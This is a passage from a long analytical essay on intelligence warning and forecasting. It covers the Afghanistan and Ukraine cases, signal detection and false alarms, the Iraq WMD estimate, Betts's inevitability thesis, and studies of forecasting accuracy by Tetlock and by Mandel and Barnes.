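Some officials were more pessimistic. Generals Mark Milley and Kenneth McKenzie testified afterwards that they had favoured keeping about 2,500 troops, and McKenzie said he had expected a full withdrawal to lead to collapse. On 13 July, 23 American diplomats in Kabul sent a confidential cable of dissent to the secretary of state, Antony Blinken. They reportedly warned that the city could fall soon after the troops left at the end of August, and urged him to speed up the evacuation. Even these dissenters expected the city to fall later than it did.

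At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that October, senators were still asking why Afghan forces had been unwilling to defend the government. The official watchdog on reconstruction spending later identified the withdrawal itself as the main cause, because it removed air support and the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. The State Department's own review found that senior officials had thought too little about worst cases and how quickly they might happen. In a 2023 summary, the White House stressed that no agency had predicted such a rapid collapse, which was true but also convenient for the people who had planned the evacuation.

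Washington therefore had adequate strategic warning but a poor estimate of how quickly the Afghan government would fall. It could have prepared for the estimate to be wrong, but doing so risked weakening that government. President Ashraf Ghani had asked the Americans not to rush people out, because Afghans would take a visible evacuation as a sign that his government was finished.

### What American and British intelligence learned about Putin's plans

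According to The Intercept (2022), American intelligence saw Russia move large forces towards Ukraine in April 2021. Most of the troops returned to their bases, but some soldiers and equipment stayed, which would make the next build-up quicker. President Vladimir Putin's intentions were harder to observe than the troops. John Sullivan, then the American ambassador in Moscow, recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *Imagining a different Russia* (2024) that there was little sign of a planned attack in the first half of 2021, but that officials recognised one by October.

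American officials have since told reporters that by then they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and learned its plans in detail, as well as its belief that Russian forces could take Kyiv in 72 hours. The British also had intercepts and human sources, and noticed that units sent to Belarus for a big exercise in September had not gone home.

In *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, Burns (2022) says that Biden sent him, as director of the CIA, to Moscow in early November to confront Putin. He found Putin leaning towards war but not yet irrevocably committed. In a later talk, excerpted in Russia Matters' *William Burns at George W. Bush Presidential Center*, Burns recalled telling Biden that he was convinced the Russians would invade. The first account fits better with the White House's position in December 2021 that Putin had not decided, and hindsight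 may have influenced the second.

According to a December briefing, Russia had about 70,000 troops near the border and was expected to have up to 175,000. Later the agencies saw Russia moving medical supplies, including blood, towards Ukraine. This was better evidence of a coming invasion than more tanks would have been, because an army that is exercising or bluffing has little need for blood.

Biden told Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, to share the evidence with allies who thought an invasion implausible, and the government also began to publish it. *Operation Overshare* (*Harper's*, 2022) dates the campaign to early December, when officials gave the *Washington Post* satellite photographs and anonymous briefings. In January Blinken said that Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to run the country under occupation. In February Britain's defence ministry published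 likely lines of attack, which proved broadly correct.

Publishing intelligence, or "prebuttal", was meant to prepare allies and spoil any pretext that Putin might stage for war. But in a CIA transcript (2022), Burns says that disclosure should remain the exception, because recklessness is the surest way to lose good intelligence. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* also identifies the danger of crying wolf. Officials had named 20 January for Russia's attack, then 16 February, then some day before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, but it came on 24 February.

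### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted the warning

Many European officials remembered that American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had been wrong. The agencies protected their sources, so allies often had to trust the same two governments on the most important evidence.

General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence services had seen the build-up but thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. French military intelligence did not accept that war was coming until the evening before it began, and its director soon lost his job.

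Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to. This was close to the American position a few weeks earlier. But he reportedly later told Burns that no invasion would happen, and he was in Ukraine for talks when it started.

In Kyiv, President Volodymyr Zelensky and his closest advisers thought Putin was bluffing. Zelensky has since said he did not expect a full-scale invasion, according to Stepanenko's report for Radio Svoboda. Ukrainian commanders prepared for an attack from the eastern regions where they had been fighting since 2014. They took the Russian force north of Kyiv for a diversion because they judged it too small to surround and capture the city and expected the forests and marshes there to stop it.

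The theory that Russia was bluffing had the same effect in 2022 as the theory of a German ultimatum had in 1941. The hidden preparations could distinguish an invasion from a bluff better than the visible army could. A convincing bluff also needs a large, visible army, but a leader who only wants to frighten his neighbour gains little from secretly choosing the people who will govern it. Suppose a minister gave an invasion a 2% chance and then accepted that all the evidence together was 50 times more likely before a war than before a bluff. The odds of an invasion would rise from 2:98 to 100:98, or about even, which is high enough to justify keeping an intelligence chief out of Kyiv.

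The Baltic states largely agreed with Washington. Estonia's foreign intelligence service wrote that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. It saw much of the same build-up as the French, which suggests that the doubters erred mainly in their theory of Putin.

Zelensky also had reasons to play the warning down even if he half believed it. Talk of war was frightening investors, and he told Biden in January to "calm down the messaging". He later said that chaos before the invasion would have made Ukraine easy to conquer, because people would have fled. His commander-in-chief wanted to mobilise faster. Earlier mobilisation might well have held ground in the south, where Russia advanced quickly, but nobody can say how much panic it would have caused.

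### Right about Moscow, wrong about Kyiv

The agencies that had correctly judged Putin's intentions expected him to win quickly. Milley reportedly told Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, according to the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on ‘will to fight’ in Afghanistan and Ukraine*. Russian forces instead withdrew from around the city after five weeks.

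| | Would Russia invade? | Would Kyiv fall quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| American and British intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| French military intelligence | Probably not | No, conquest would cost too much |
| Ukraine's leaders | Not on this scale | No |
| What happened | Yes | No |

The French were largely right about how difficult it would be to conquer Ukraine, but they wrongly concluded that Putin would not attack. To predict his decision, they needed to know how difficult he thought it would be. Burns reports that Putin expected little effective resistance and a quick, easy victory. He adds that it was never "career-enhancing" in Putin's small circle to question his judgement. Golikov was in a similar position in 1941. The Americans shared Putin's low opinion of Ukraine's chances, so an invasion looked less foolish to them than to the French. This mistake may have helped them believe the intelligence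 about Moscow's plans.

In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 report, O'Brien and the strategist Eliot Cohen say that leading experts misjudged the two armies with remarkable certainty. In the foreword, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), the historian Hew Strachan attributes the error partly to a habit of starting with numbers from *The Military Balance*, an annual handbook. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160.

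But Russia massed fewer than 200,000 men, so its invading force was about the size of Ukraine's regular army. Strachan puts the front at roughly 1,000 kilometres, or 175 Russians per kilometre, many of them drivers and clerks. He goes too far in denying that Russia had a 3-to-1 advantage anywhere. Researchers later estimated that it had a 12-to-1 advantage north of Kyiv at first, because Ukraine had put its best brigades in the east. Russia still could not take the capital.

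The analysts left out some factors that were hard to measure, such as morale, but they also left out terrain, which was easier to assess. Two American specialists had argued that Ukraine was too vast for its weaker army to defend, but the same distances were a greater problem for the attacker. The ground was not frozen in late February, so Russian columns had to keep to the roads. Russia had brought supplies for a campaign of only a few days, and many of its troops learned late that they were going to war.

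Strachan also describes a data failure inside allied governments. American, British and Canadian instructors had spent years training Ukrainian soldiers and knew how much they had improved. At least in Britain, officials filed the instructors' reports under defence cooperation and did not pass them to the people assessing a possible war.

American analysts also expected Russia to fight as the United States had fought in Iraq, with overwhelming air strikes followed by the rapid capture of the capital. Many forecast that an insurgency against the occupiers would follow, as it had in Iraq. Ukraine instead combined regular defence with sabotage and local volunteers from the first day.

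Specialists on the Russian military have a partial defence. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) concedes that most of them were surprised, but cautions against sweeping conclusions about Russian power. CNAS (2022) points out that the invasion plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises and lacked a single commander, and that Russian officers had falsified reports. Someone who had studied the doctrine would therefore have expected a better campaign. This defence excuses the think tanks more than the intelligence agencies, which knew a good deal about the plan.

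The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. If so, the experts should have sounded much less sure.

### Will to fight

In May 2022 Senator Angus King told the heads of the US intelligence agencies that they had made opposite mistakes within a year. They had expected the Afghan army to last up to a year and Ukraine to lose in two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *US spy chiefs defend Russia-Ukraine intelligence, say China even tougher*. On paper, the Afghan and Russian armies each had about four times as many men as their opponents, but the Afghan army dissolved and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv.

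General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, answered that the agencies had never jointly concluded that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight, and that the error concerned their capacity. In March he had told senators that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight, which he called "a bad assessment". Both statements can be true, since in March he was describing his own view rather than the agencies' joint one. Haines admitted at the March hearing that the agencies had also done less well at predicting the Russian army's problems, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports.

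Some evidence of Ukrainian resolve was public. In December 2021, about a third of Ukrainians surveyed by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology said they would take up arms if Russian troops came to their town. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do under fire, but a third of the adults in a country of about 40 million is millions of people. Analysts may also have overcorrected for Kabul, where they had been too hopeful six months earlier.

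O'Brien argues that this mistaken pessimism limited military aid before the invasion, because weapons seemed pointless if the war would be over in days. Senator Tom Cotton feared that governments had held back arms because they expected the Russians to capture them. Britain did send about 2,000 light anti-tank missiles in January, which suggests that a gloomy forecast did not rule out aid.

By May 2022 the agencies had begun an internal review of how they assess will to fight and capacity, using Afghanistan and Ukraine as cases, according to KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster. Haines said they were looking at different methods. They have published little about what changed, so outsiders can judge the results only by later forecasts. A leaked assessment from February 2023 correctly predicted modest gains for Ukraine's coming counteroffensive. Anyone who had concluded from 2022 that pessimism about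 Ukraine was always mistaken would have dismissed it.

### What makes a warning persuasive

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, and his colleagues Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warning as an attempt to persuade. In *Warning about War* (2019) they ask why officials notice and believe some warnings of conflict but not others, and they object to the usual habit of blaming only the recipients. A warning is more likely to succeed if its source has a good reputation with the recipient, if it is specific, and if it includes something the recipient can do. Recipients also resist a warning that would force them to give up a policy they are committed to.

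The table applies these four features to the three cases.

| | Stalin, 1941 | Washington, 2021 | Paris, Berlin and Kyiv, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Churchill wanted an ally; some agents had given dates that passed | Diplomats on the spot, contradicting official estimates | Good on troop movements, damaged by Iraq |
| Specificity | Enemy clear, dates conflicting | Collapse soon after August | Plan and routes clear, dates slipping |
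| Action | Alert the army, at the risk of provoking Hitler | Evacuate sooner, at the risk of causing panic | Arm, mobilise and prepare sanctions |
| Stakes | His pact with Hitler | The plan for an orderly withdrawal | Diplomacy with Moscow; Ukraine's economy |

Such a table is easy to fill in with hindsight. A fairer test would rate many warnings on the four features before checking how officials responded. A warning's persuasiveness also doesn't show that it is true. The 2003 case against Iraq was specific, proposed an action and suited leaders who already wanted to act, but its central claims were false.

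A warning can be useful even to people who don't believe it. The American campaign did not stop Putin or convince most of Europe, but officials had drawn up sanctions in case the Americans were right. Western governments imposed the first severe ones within days of the invasion. At a hearing in May 2022, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee credited the published intelligence with strengthening the international response. When Russian troops crossed the border, allied governments could see that Washington had described the attack in advance, and few of them took Moscow's version seriously.

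## How many false alarms does reliable warning cost?

Three times, officials gave a date for Russia's attack on Ukraine that passed before the invasion began. Any service that warns early enough to be useful will sometimes warn of attacks that never come. A government could avoid nearly all surprises by treating every troop movement as the start of a war, but it would wear out its army and people would stop believing its warnings. How many false alarms it should accept depends on how good its evidence is and how burdensome each response is.

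### Hits, misses and false alarms

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1940s and 1950s, partly from work on radar. It sorts any warning system's results into four kinds. An alarm followed by an attack is a hit, and an attack without an alarm is a miss. An alarm with no attack is a false alarm, and a week with neither is a correct silence.

Suppose an enemy attacks in 2 weeks out of 1,000, which is about 19 years. A warning system catches 90% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. On average, the results would be:

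| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 1.8 hits | 49.9 false alarms |
| **No alarm** | 0.2 misses | 948.1 correct silences |

Only 1.8 of the 51.7 alarms are true, or about 3.5%. The system is quite good, since by Bayes' rule an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.2% to 3.5%. But quiet weeks outnumber weeks with attacks by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate in quiet weeks produces far more false alarms than there are attacks.

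Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of quiet weeks with an alarm (5%), and others use it to mean the share of alarms that are false (96.5%). A general who hears that the system has a 5% false alarm rate may think that 95% of its alarms are true.

A system that never raised an alarm would be right in 998 weeks out of 1,000, compared with 950 for this one. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he denied his worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he said he was wrong only twice.

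Now suppose the system adds up the warning signs into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores are usually higher before an attack, but some quiet weeks also score highly. Suppose also that the scores in both kinds of week follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the effects of moving the threshold and of improving the evidence.

| System | Attacks caught | Quiet weeks with an alarm | False alarms in 1,000 weeks | Alarms that are true |
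|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 99% | 27% | 274 | 0.7% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 50 | 3.5% |
| Higher threshold | 73% | 1% | 10 | 13% |
| Better evidence | 95% | 1% | 10 | 16% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence, such as decoded enemy messages, can reduce both because it separates the scores of dangerous weeks from those of quiet ones. A government can lower its threshold the day after a disaster, but recruiting agents and training linguists to get better evidence takes years.

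### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *C* the cost of a precaution and *L* the loss that the precaution would avert. Acting costs *C* whether or not the attack comes. Doing nothing costs *L* if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, so *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. *C*/*L* is therefore $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two thirds of his alarms were false.

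By the same arithmetic, an alarm that implies a 3.5% chance of attack can justify a cheap precaution. Suppose cancelling leave and dispersing aircraft costs $10 million and would save $1 billion if an attack came. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of attack is above 1%, so the army should act. Over the 19 years, it would spend about $520 million on its 52 responses and save an average of $1.8 billion. If it instead mobilised its reserves each time, at a cost of $100 million, it would spend $5.2 billion to save the same amount. An intelligence service should therefore report a probability rather than just sound an alarm, because the same estimate can justify one response and not another.

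*L* includes only the loss the precaution would prevent, while *C* includes every harm it might do, such as provoking the enemy or starting the panic that Afghanistan's president feared in 2021. These harms are hard to estimate, and people who dislike a precaution can always find reasons to set *C* higher.

The rule also distinguishes a low threshold for acting from a high estimate of the danger. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that in late 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney said that even a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon had to count as a certainty "in terms of our response". A 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies a good deal of expensive precaution, but not every response that certainty would, since some responses might do more than a hundredth of the harm they are meant to prevent.

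### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The American Interest (2007) describes the estimate as "asserting confidently" that Iraq had such weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003. American inspectors found no active programme or stockpiles, only remnants from before 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. President George W. Bush's government had been preparing for war before the agencies wrote the estimate, so the estimate was not the only cause.

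| Evidence | How most agencies read it | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes | Parts for centrifuges to enrich uranium | Bodies for artillery rockets |
| A defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described factories on trucks | Mobile production of biological weapons | He made it up |
| Satellites photographed more tanker trucks at munitions sites | Iraq was moving chemical weapons | Probably ordinary tankers, at sites that satellites had begun to photograph more often |
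| Iraq could not account for weapons made in the 1980s | It had hidden them | It had destroyed them and kept poor records |

Analysts had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. He had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, and for years he had hidden parts of his programmes from United Nations inspectors. But the analysts assumed, without testing it, that he would co-operate if he had nothing left to hide, so they took his obstruction as evidence of weapons. When they found little direct evidence, they concluded that he was hiding it well. A lack of evidence could not count against this theory, just as the Shah's restraint could not count against the CIA's theory about him, because the CIA found it reassuring.

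Saddam had reasons to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that he had wanted to satisfy the United Nations enough to end sanctions while leaving Iran unsure whether he was armed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that much of the obstruction was less deliberate, because Iraqi officials were afraid to admit past deceit and Saddam could not fully control his subordinates. On either account, the obstruction would have looked much the same with or without weapons, so its likelihood ratio was not far from 1.

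A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that they had collected little good information, relied on Curveball despite doubts about him, and failed to tell readers how thin the evidence was. In effect, analysts had demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. The commission found no case of political pressure changing a judgement, although it conceded that the atmosphere before the war discouraged scepticism. It was not asked to examine how politicians had used the intelligence.

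Jervis, who had earlier reviewed the CIA's work on Iran, largely agreed about pressure but thought official inquiries had expected too much from better procedures. He thought the most plausible reading of the evidence was that Iraq had weapons. Without their mistakes, the analysts would have been less certain but probably would have reached the same conclusion. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites this work to argue that a wrong judgement isn't necessarily unreasonable.

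Being less certain could still have mattered a great deal. A 70% chance that Iraq had weapons is more than enough to justify inspections but a much weaker case for an invasion. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites, including some suggested by foreign intelligence services, without finding a hidden arsenal. Each fruitless visit should have lowered the estimate a little further.

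The Dupuy Institute's *Intelligence Failures* (2022) repeats a press description of the State Department's intelligence bureau as the leading dissenter in 2002. But the bureau dissented mainly about Iraq's nuclear programme and accepted much of the rest. The Energy Department's experts also doubted that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. So the available evidence could have supported a better estimate of the nuclear danger, but there is less sign that anyone had grounds to dismiss the other claims.

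### Did earlier misses cause the mistake?

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American intelligence had thought. Analysts did not want to underestimate Saddam again. Both the commission and Jervis treat this experience as part of the explanation. Officials also learned from the attacks of September 2001 to connect scattered clues and to worry more about missing a threat than exaggerating one.

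The lesson of 1991 probably contributed, because it concerned the same country and the same programme. The September 2001 attacks can't have created the belief that Iraq had kept some weapons, since American analysts and several foreign services already suspected it. The attacks more likely made officials less tolerant of doubt and more willing to go to war on an uncertain estimate, which in signal detection terms means that they lowered the threshold while the evidence was still poor.

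Agencies have overcorrected in other ways. According to the Federation of American Scientists' discussion of Betts's 2007 book, agencies restricted the sharing of secrets after a CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, was caught spying for Moscow, then widened it after the September 2001 attacks. The wider access helped an American soldier, Chelsea Manning, copy hundreds of thousands of diplomatic and military documents in 2010.

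### Do people stop responding?

Weather forecasters have studied repeated alarms more thoroughly than intelligence services have. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) says people have long expected false alarms to make the public sceptical and then insensitive to the risk, and the evidence partly supports this view.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The researchers adjusted for several other differences between areas, but some may remain.

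The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and that a local forecaster is certain this killed people in the 2011 season. In Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed about 160 people that year, the National Weather Service found that many residents had stopped taking sirens seriously because they heard them so often. People gave these accounts afterward, when they were looking for a reason.

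Other research found weaker effects. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but struck elsewhere. Most said the false alarms would have little influence on whether they left next time. In an experiment published in 2015, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide when to treat roads against ice. More false alarms reduced the volunteers' trust and worsened their decisions, but modest reductions in false alarms barely helped. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more. PrepareCenter likewise advises forecasters to include the uncertainty in every warning and to explain afterwards why an alarm was false.

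Roulston and Smith ask what a forecaster should do if false alarms reduce compliance. Let *q* be the probability that people act on a warning. The expected cost of warning them is then

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*

The first part is the cost of responding, and the second is the expected loss when people ignore the warning. If *q* is the same whatever the forecaster does, the best threshold is still *C*/*L*. But suppose people respond more often when the forecaster warns only of likely events. The simplest version assumes that *q* equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets a 30% response, and that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When *C* is very small relative to *L*, the best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%. Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings, which seems far too high if everyone obeys.

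This result doesn't transfer well to war. Roulston and Smith also modelled rare events, for which forecasters seldom have grounds to give a high probability. If the public also tolerated very few false alarms, raising the threshold usually saved less than 5% of the expected cost, because the forecaster rarely had a warning strong enough for people to heed. They add that nobody knows the real relationship between false alarms and compliance, and that people watch what their neighbours do.

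The evidence on governments consists only of individual cases. According to a letter that Betts cites, Elazar complained that after the alert of May 1973 he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In 2022, European officials were still discounting American warnings because of the false alarm over Iraq nineteen years earlier. This suggests that one serious false alarm can damage trust in warnings more than many minor ones, but two cases can't establish it.

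### Attacks that an alarm prevents

A correct warning can look like a false alarm because it prevented the attack. If a government receives a warning and puts its army on alert, the enemy may see that it has lost surprise and cancel the attack. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, wrote in 1976 that the intelligence service's success would then appear as "the falsification of its predictions". Grabo makes the same complaint in *Warning Intelligence*, writing that "a non-event attracts no attention."

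Suppose a warning service raises 100 alarms, and the government goes on alert each time. The enemy intends to attack in 10 of those cases but calls off eight of the attacks when it sees the alert. The record will show two true alarms and 98 false ones. An official who relies on that record will conclude that the chance of attack after an alarm is 2%, although it would be 10% if the government did not go on alert. If an alert is justified whenever the chance of attack is above 5%, he will stop ordering alerts even though they prevent eight of the ten intended attacks.

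In July 1990 Iraq massed troops near Kuwait. The United States did little to stop it, and Iraq invaded. In October 1994 Iraqi divisions moved towards Kuwait again. This time the United States rushed forces to the region, and the Iraqis withdrew. The American response may have prevented a second invasion, or Saddam may only have been making a threat.

People who issue warnings can also misuse this argument, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the event. To check the claim, an investigator needs evidence from the other side, such as attack orders, captured plans or officers' testimony. Without such evidence, the alarm should not be counted as either a correct warning or a false alarm.

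### Why Betts thought failures inevitable

Betts published his argument in 1978, after the Vietnam War and a series of congressional inquiries into American intelligence. The argument has five main premises, and an essay on E-International Relations sets it out in detail.

1. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous. There may be too little of it, or so much that it supports several conclusions.
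2. Analysts respond to ambiguity by hedging, which leaves leaders free to choose the interpretation that suits their policy.
3. Leaders make the worst mistakes. They have fixed ideas and little time, and they often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.
4. Reforms decay. They cost time and money every day, while the disaster they are meant to prevent may not come for decades.
5. Most remedies create new problems. Assuming the worst is expensive and makes people less sensitive to real threats. An official devil's advocate is easy to ignore. Merging agencies removes competing views.

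He concluded that reforms can make failure less likely but can't eliminate it, and that people need some tolerance for disaster.

The third premise partly conflicts with the first. If the evidence was ambiguous, a leader who rejected a warning was less clearly at fault. Betts needs cases where the evidence was good enough to blame the leader, but a more receptive leader might have got those cases right.

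The fifth premise has held up well. The Robb-Silberman commission recommended more centres to bring analysis together. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of Betts's later book, reports his objection that such centres reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information. In *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, an interview with Gwertzman after a failed attempt to bomb an airliner in 2009, Betts says that reducing one risk sometimes raises another.

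Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, drew on psychology and the study of organisations to argue that accuracy alone is a poor test of warnings, because their value depends on the policy they serve. The threshold rule supports this, since the same 3.5% forecast is valuable to an army that can disperse its aircraft with little disruption and useless to one that can only mobilise everyone. Chan also distrusted case studies written after the event, for the reasons that hindsight experiments suggest.

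Chan's third argument was that adding rival agencies, as reformers in other countries then proposed, probably wouldn't fix the problems behind past surprises and might make them worse. Betts points out that the United States already had counterparts to most of the changes proposed in Israel after 1973, such as a central intelligence adviser and a research bureau in the foreign ministry, yet it also failed to foresee the October war.

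### Can better warning change the odds?

The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite replied to Betts in the 1980s that leaders usually act on warnings that are both accurate and credible. Dahl later compared cases where warning failed with cases where attacks were foiled, and argued that precise intelligence explains the difference. If they are right, surprise results from a shortage of good evidence, which governments can reduce.

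In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) derives two propositions from Betts: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, and failures are inevitable anyway. Wirtz objects that finding good signals before a success doesn't show that they were absent before a failure. He points to Charles Allen, the American official responsible for warning of wars, who told the White House about eight days before the 1990 invasion that Iraq could soon seize much of Kuwait. The government took no action to prevent it. In Wirtz's reading, even Levite's and Dahl's cases suggest that what varies most is whether leaders receive a warning and accept that they must act on it.

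Allen's warning is a good counterexample, though a week's notice left Washington few options, and Arab leaders were assuring US officials that Saddam was bluffing. Wirtz's first proposition is harder to accept, because very little of the evidence before Pearl Harbor pointed to Hawaii.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. A service that catches 90% of attacks has only a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row, so over a long enough period it will almost certainly miss one. A service that catches 99% has an 82% chance. Betts is right that no reform will prevent every surprise, but his argument doesn't rule out making surprises less frequent.

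The American judge Richard Posner (2005) argues that it is dangerous to believe that reorganisation can make intelligence fail-safe, because this belief encourages governments to neglect other defences, such as stocks of vaccine against a biological attack. Such defences also reduce the need for early alarms, because the less a country would lose by being surprised, the more likely an attack must be before an emergency response is worthwhile. With more regular troops on the Golan Heights in 1973, Israel could have waited more safely for stronger evidence before calling up its reserves.

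## How accurate are forecasts of world politics, and what improves them?

An army that disperses its aircraft whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1% needs analysts who can tell 1% from 10%. For most of the twentieth century nobody knew whether analysts could do this, because they seldom stated probabilities as numbers and hardly anyone checked their forecasts against what happened. The best evidence comes from the few researchers who did check.

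### Tetlock's 284 experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to estimate the probability of political and economic events. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), David Epstein's article in The Atlantic, reports that 284 specialists, with an average of more than 12 years' experience, gave 82,361 estimates over two decades.

Most questions offered three outcomes. For example, an expert might divide ten points among three ranges of economic growth: below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the 2005 book that reported the results, explains that Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate things that happen from things that don't.

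Tetlock compared the experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, a guesser that always gives each of the three possible outcomes a one-third probability. This guesser is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the three outcomes happens, but has no discrimination. The average expert did only slightly better. Summarising the study in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that simply predicting that recent trends would continue slightly beat the average expert, and that statistical models beat everyone. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts.

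Even the experts' most confident forecasts were often wrong, which should worry anyone who relies on a reassuring estimate. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called "sure things" did not. They did no better in their own fields than outside them, and access to secret information did not help.

Their style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels of "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and trusted none of them completely. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination, partly because they were more willing to change their minds. When a result surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence should have lowered an estimate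 from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to 62% and a typical hedgehog to 74%. The Israeli officers who fitted every report into the conception in 1973 were reasoning like hedgehogs.

Hedgehogs had different big ideas, so their errors partly cancelled out when their forecasts were averaged. The average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average.

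In *Tackling Tetlock*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately chose difficult and controversial questions. He argues that experts would have done far better than random guessing on easy ones, such as whether France would invade Germany next year. Caplan is right that the study doesn't show that experts know little. But the difficulty of the questions cannot explain why the experts were less accurate than a rule that assumed trends would continue, because Tetlock applied that rule to the same questions.

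### Why Canada's analysts did so much better

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

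The forecast was on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

| | Tetlock's experts | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | The researcher | The analysts and their managers |
| Time ahead | Often several years | Mostly up to a year |
| Review | None; answers were anonymous | Managers and colleagues |
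| Usual error | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |
| Variation in outcomes explained | About 20% for the best forecasters | 76% |

The last row measures discrimination. It would be zero if the forecasts were no higher for events that happened than for those that didn't, and 100% if they separated the two perfectly.

Much of the difference may come from the questions. Little changes in most countries in six months. Suppose that 95% of governments survive that long, and that an analyst writes half his forecasts about survival and half about collapse. Someone who gave every government a 95% chance of survival and a 5% chance of collapse would explain 81% of the variation in outcomes without knowing anything about any country. Mandel and Barnes do not report how such a rule would have done on the Canadian forecasts, so it is hard to say how much skill the 76% represents.

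Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts but could score only 2,013, because the rest were worded too vaguely. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. Forecasts that analysts had highlighted as key judgements were as accurate as the others, and those made with near certainty were worse than the others at separating events that happened from events that did not. These tests are useful but indirect, since a key judgement can also be easy.

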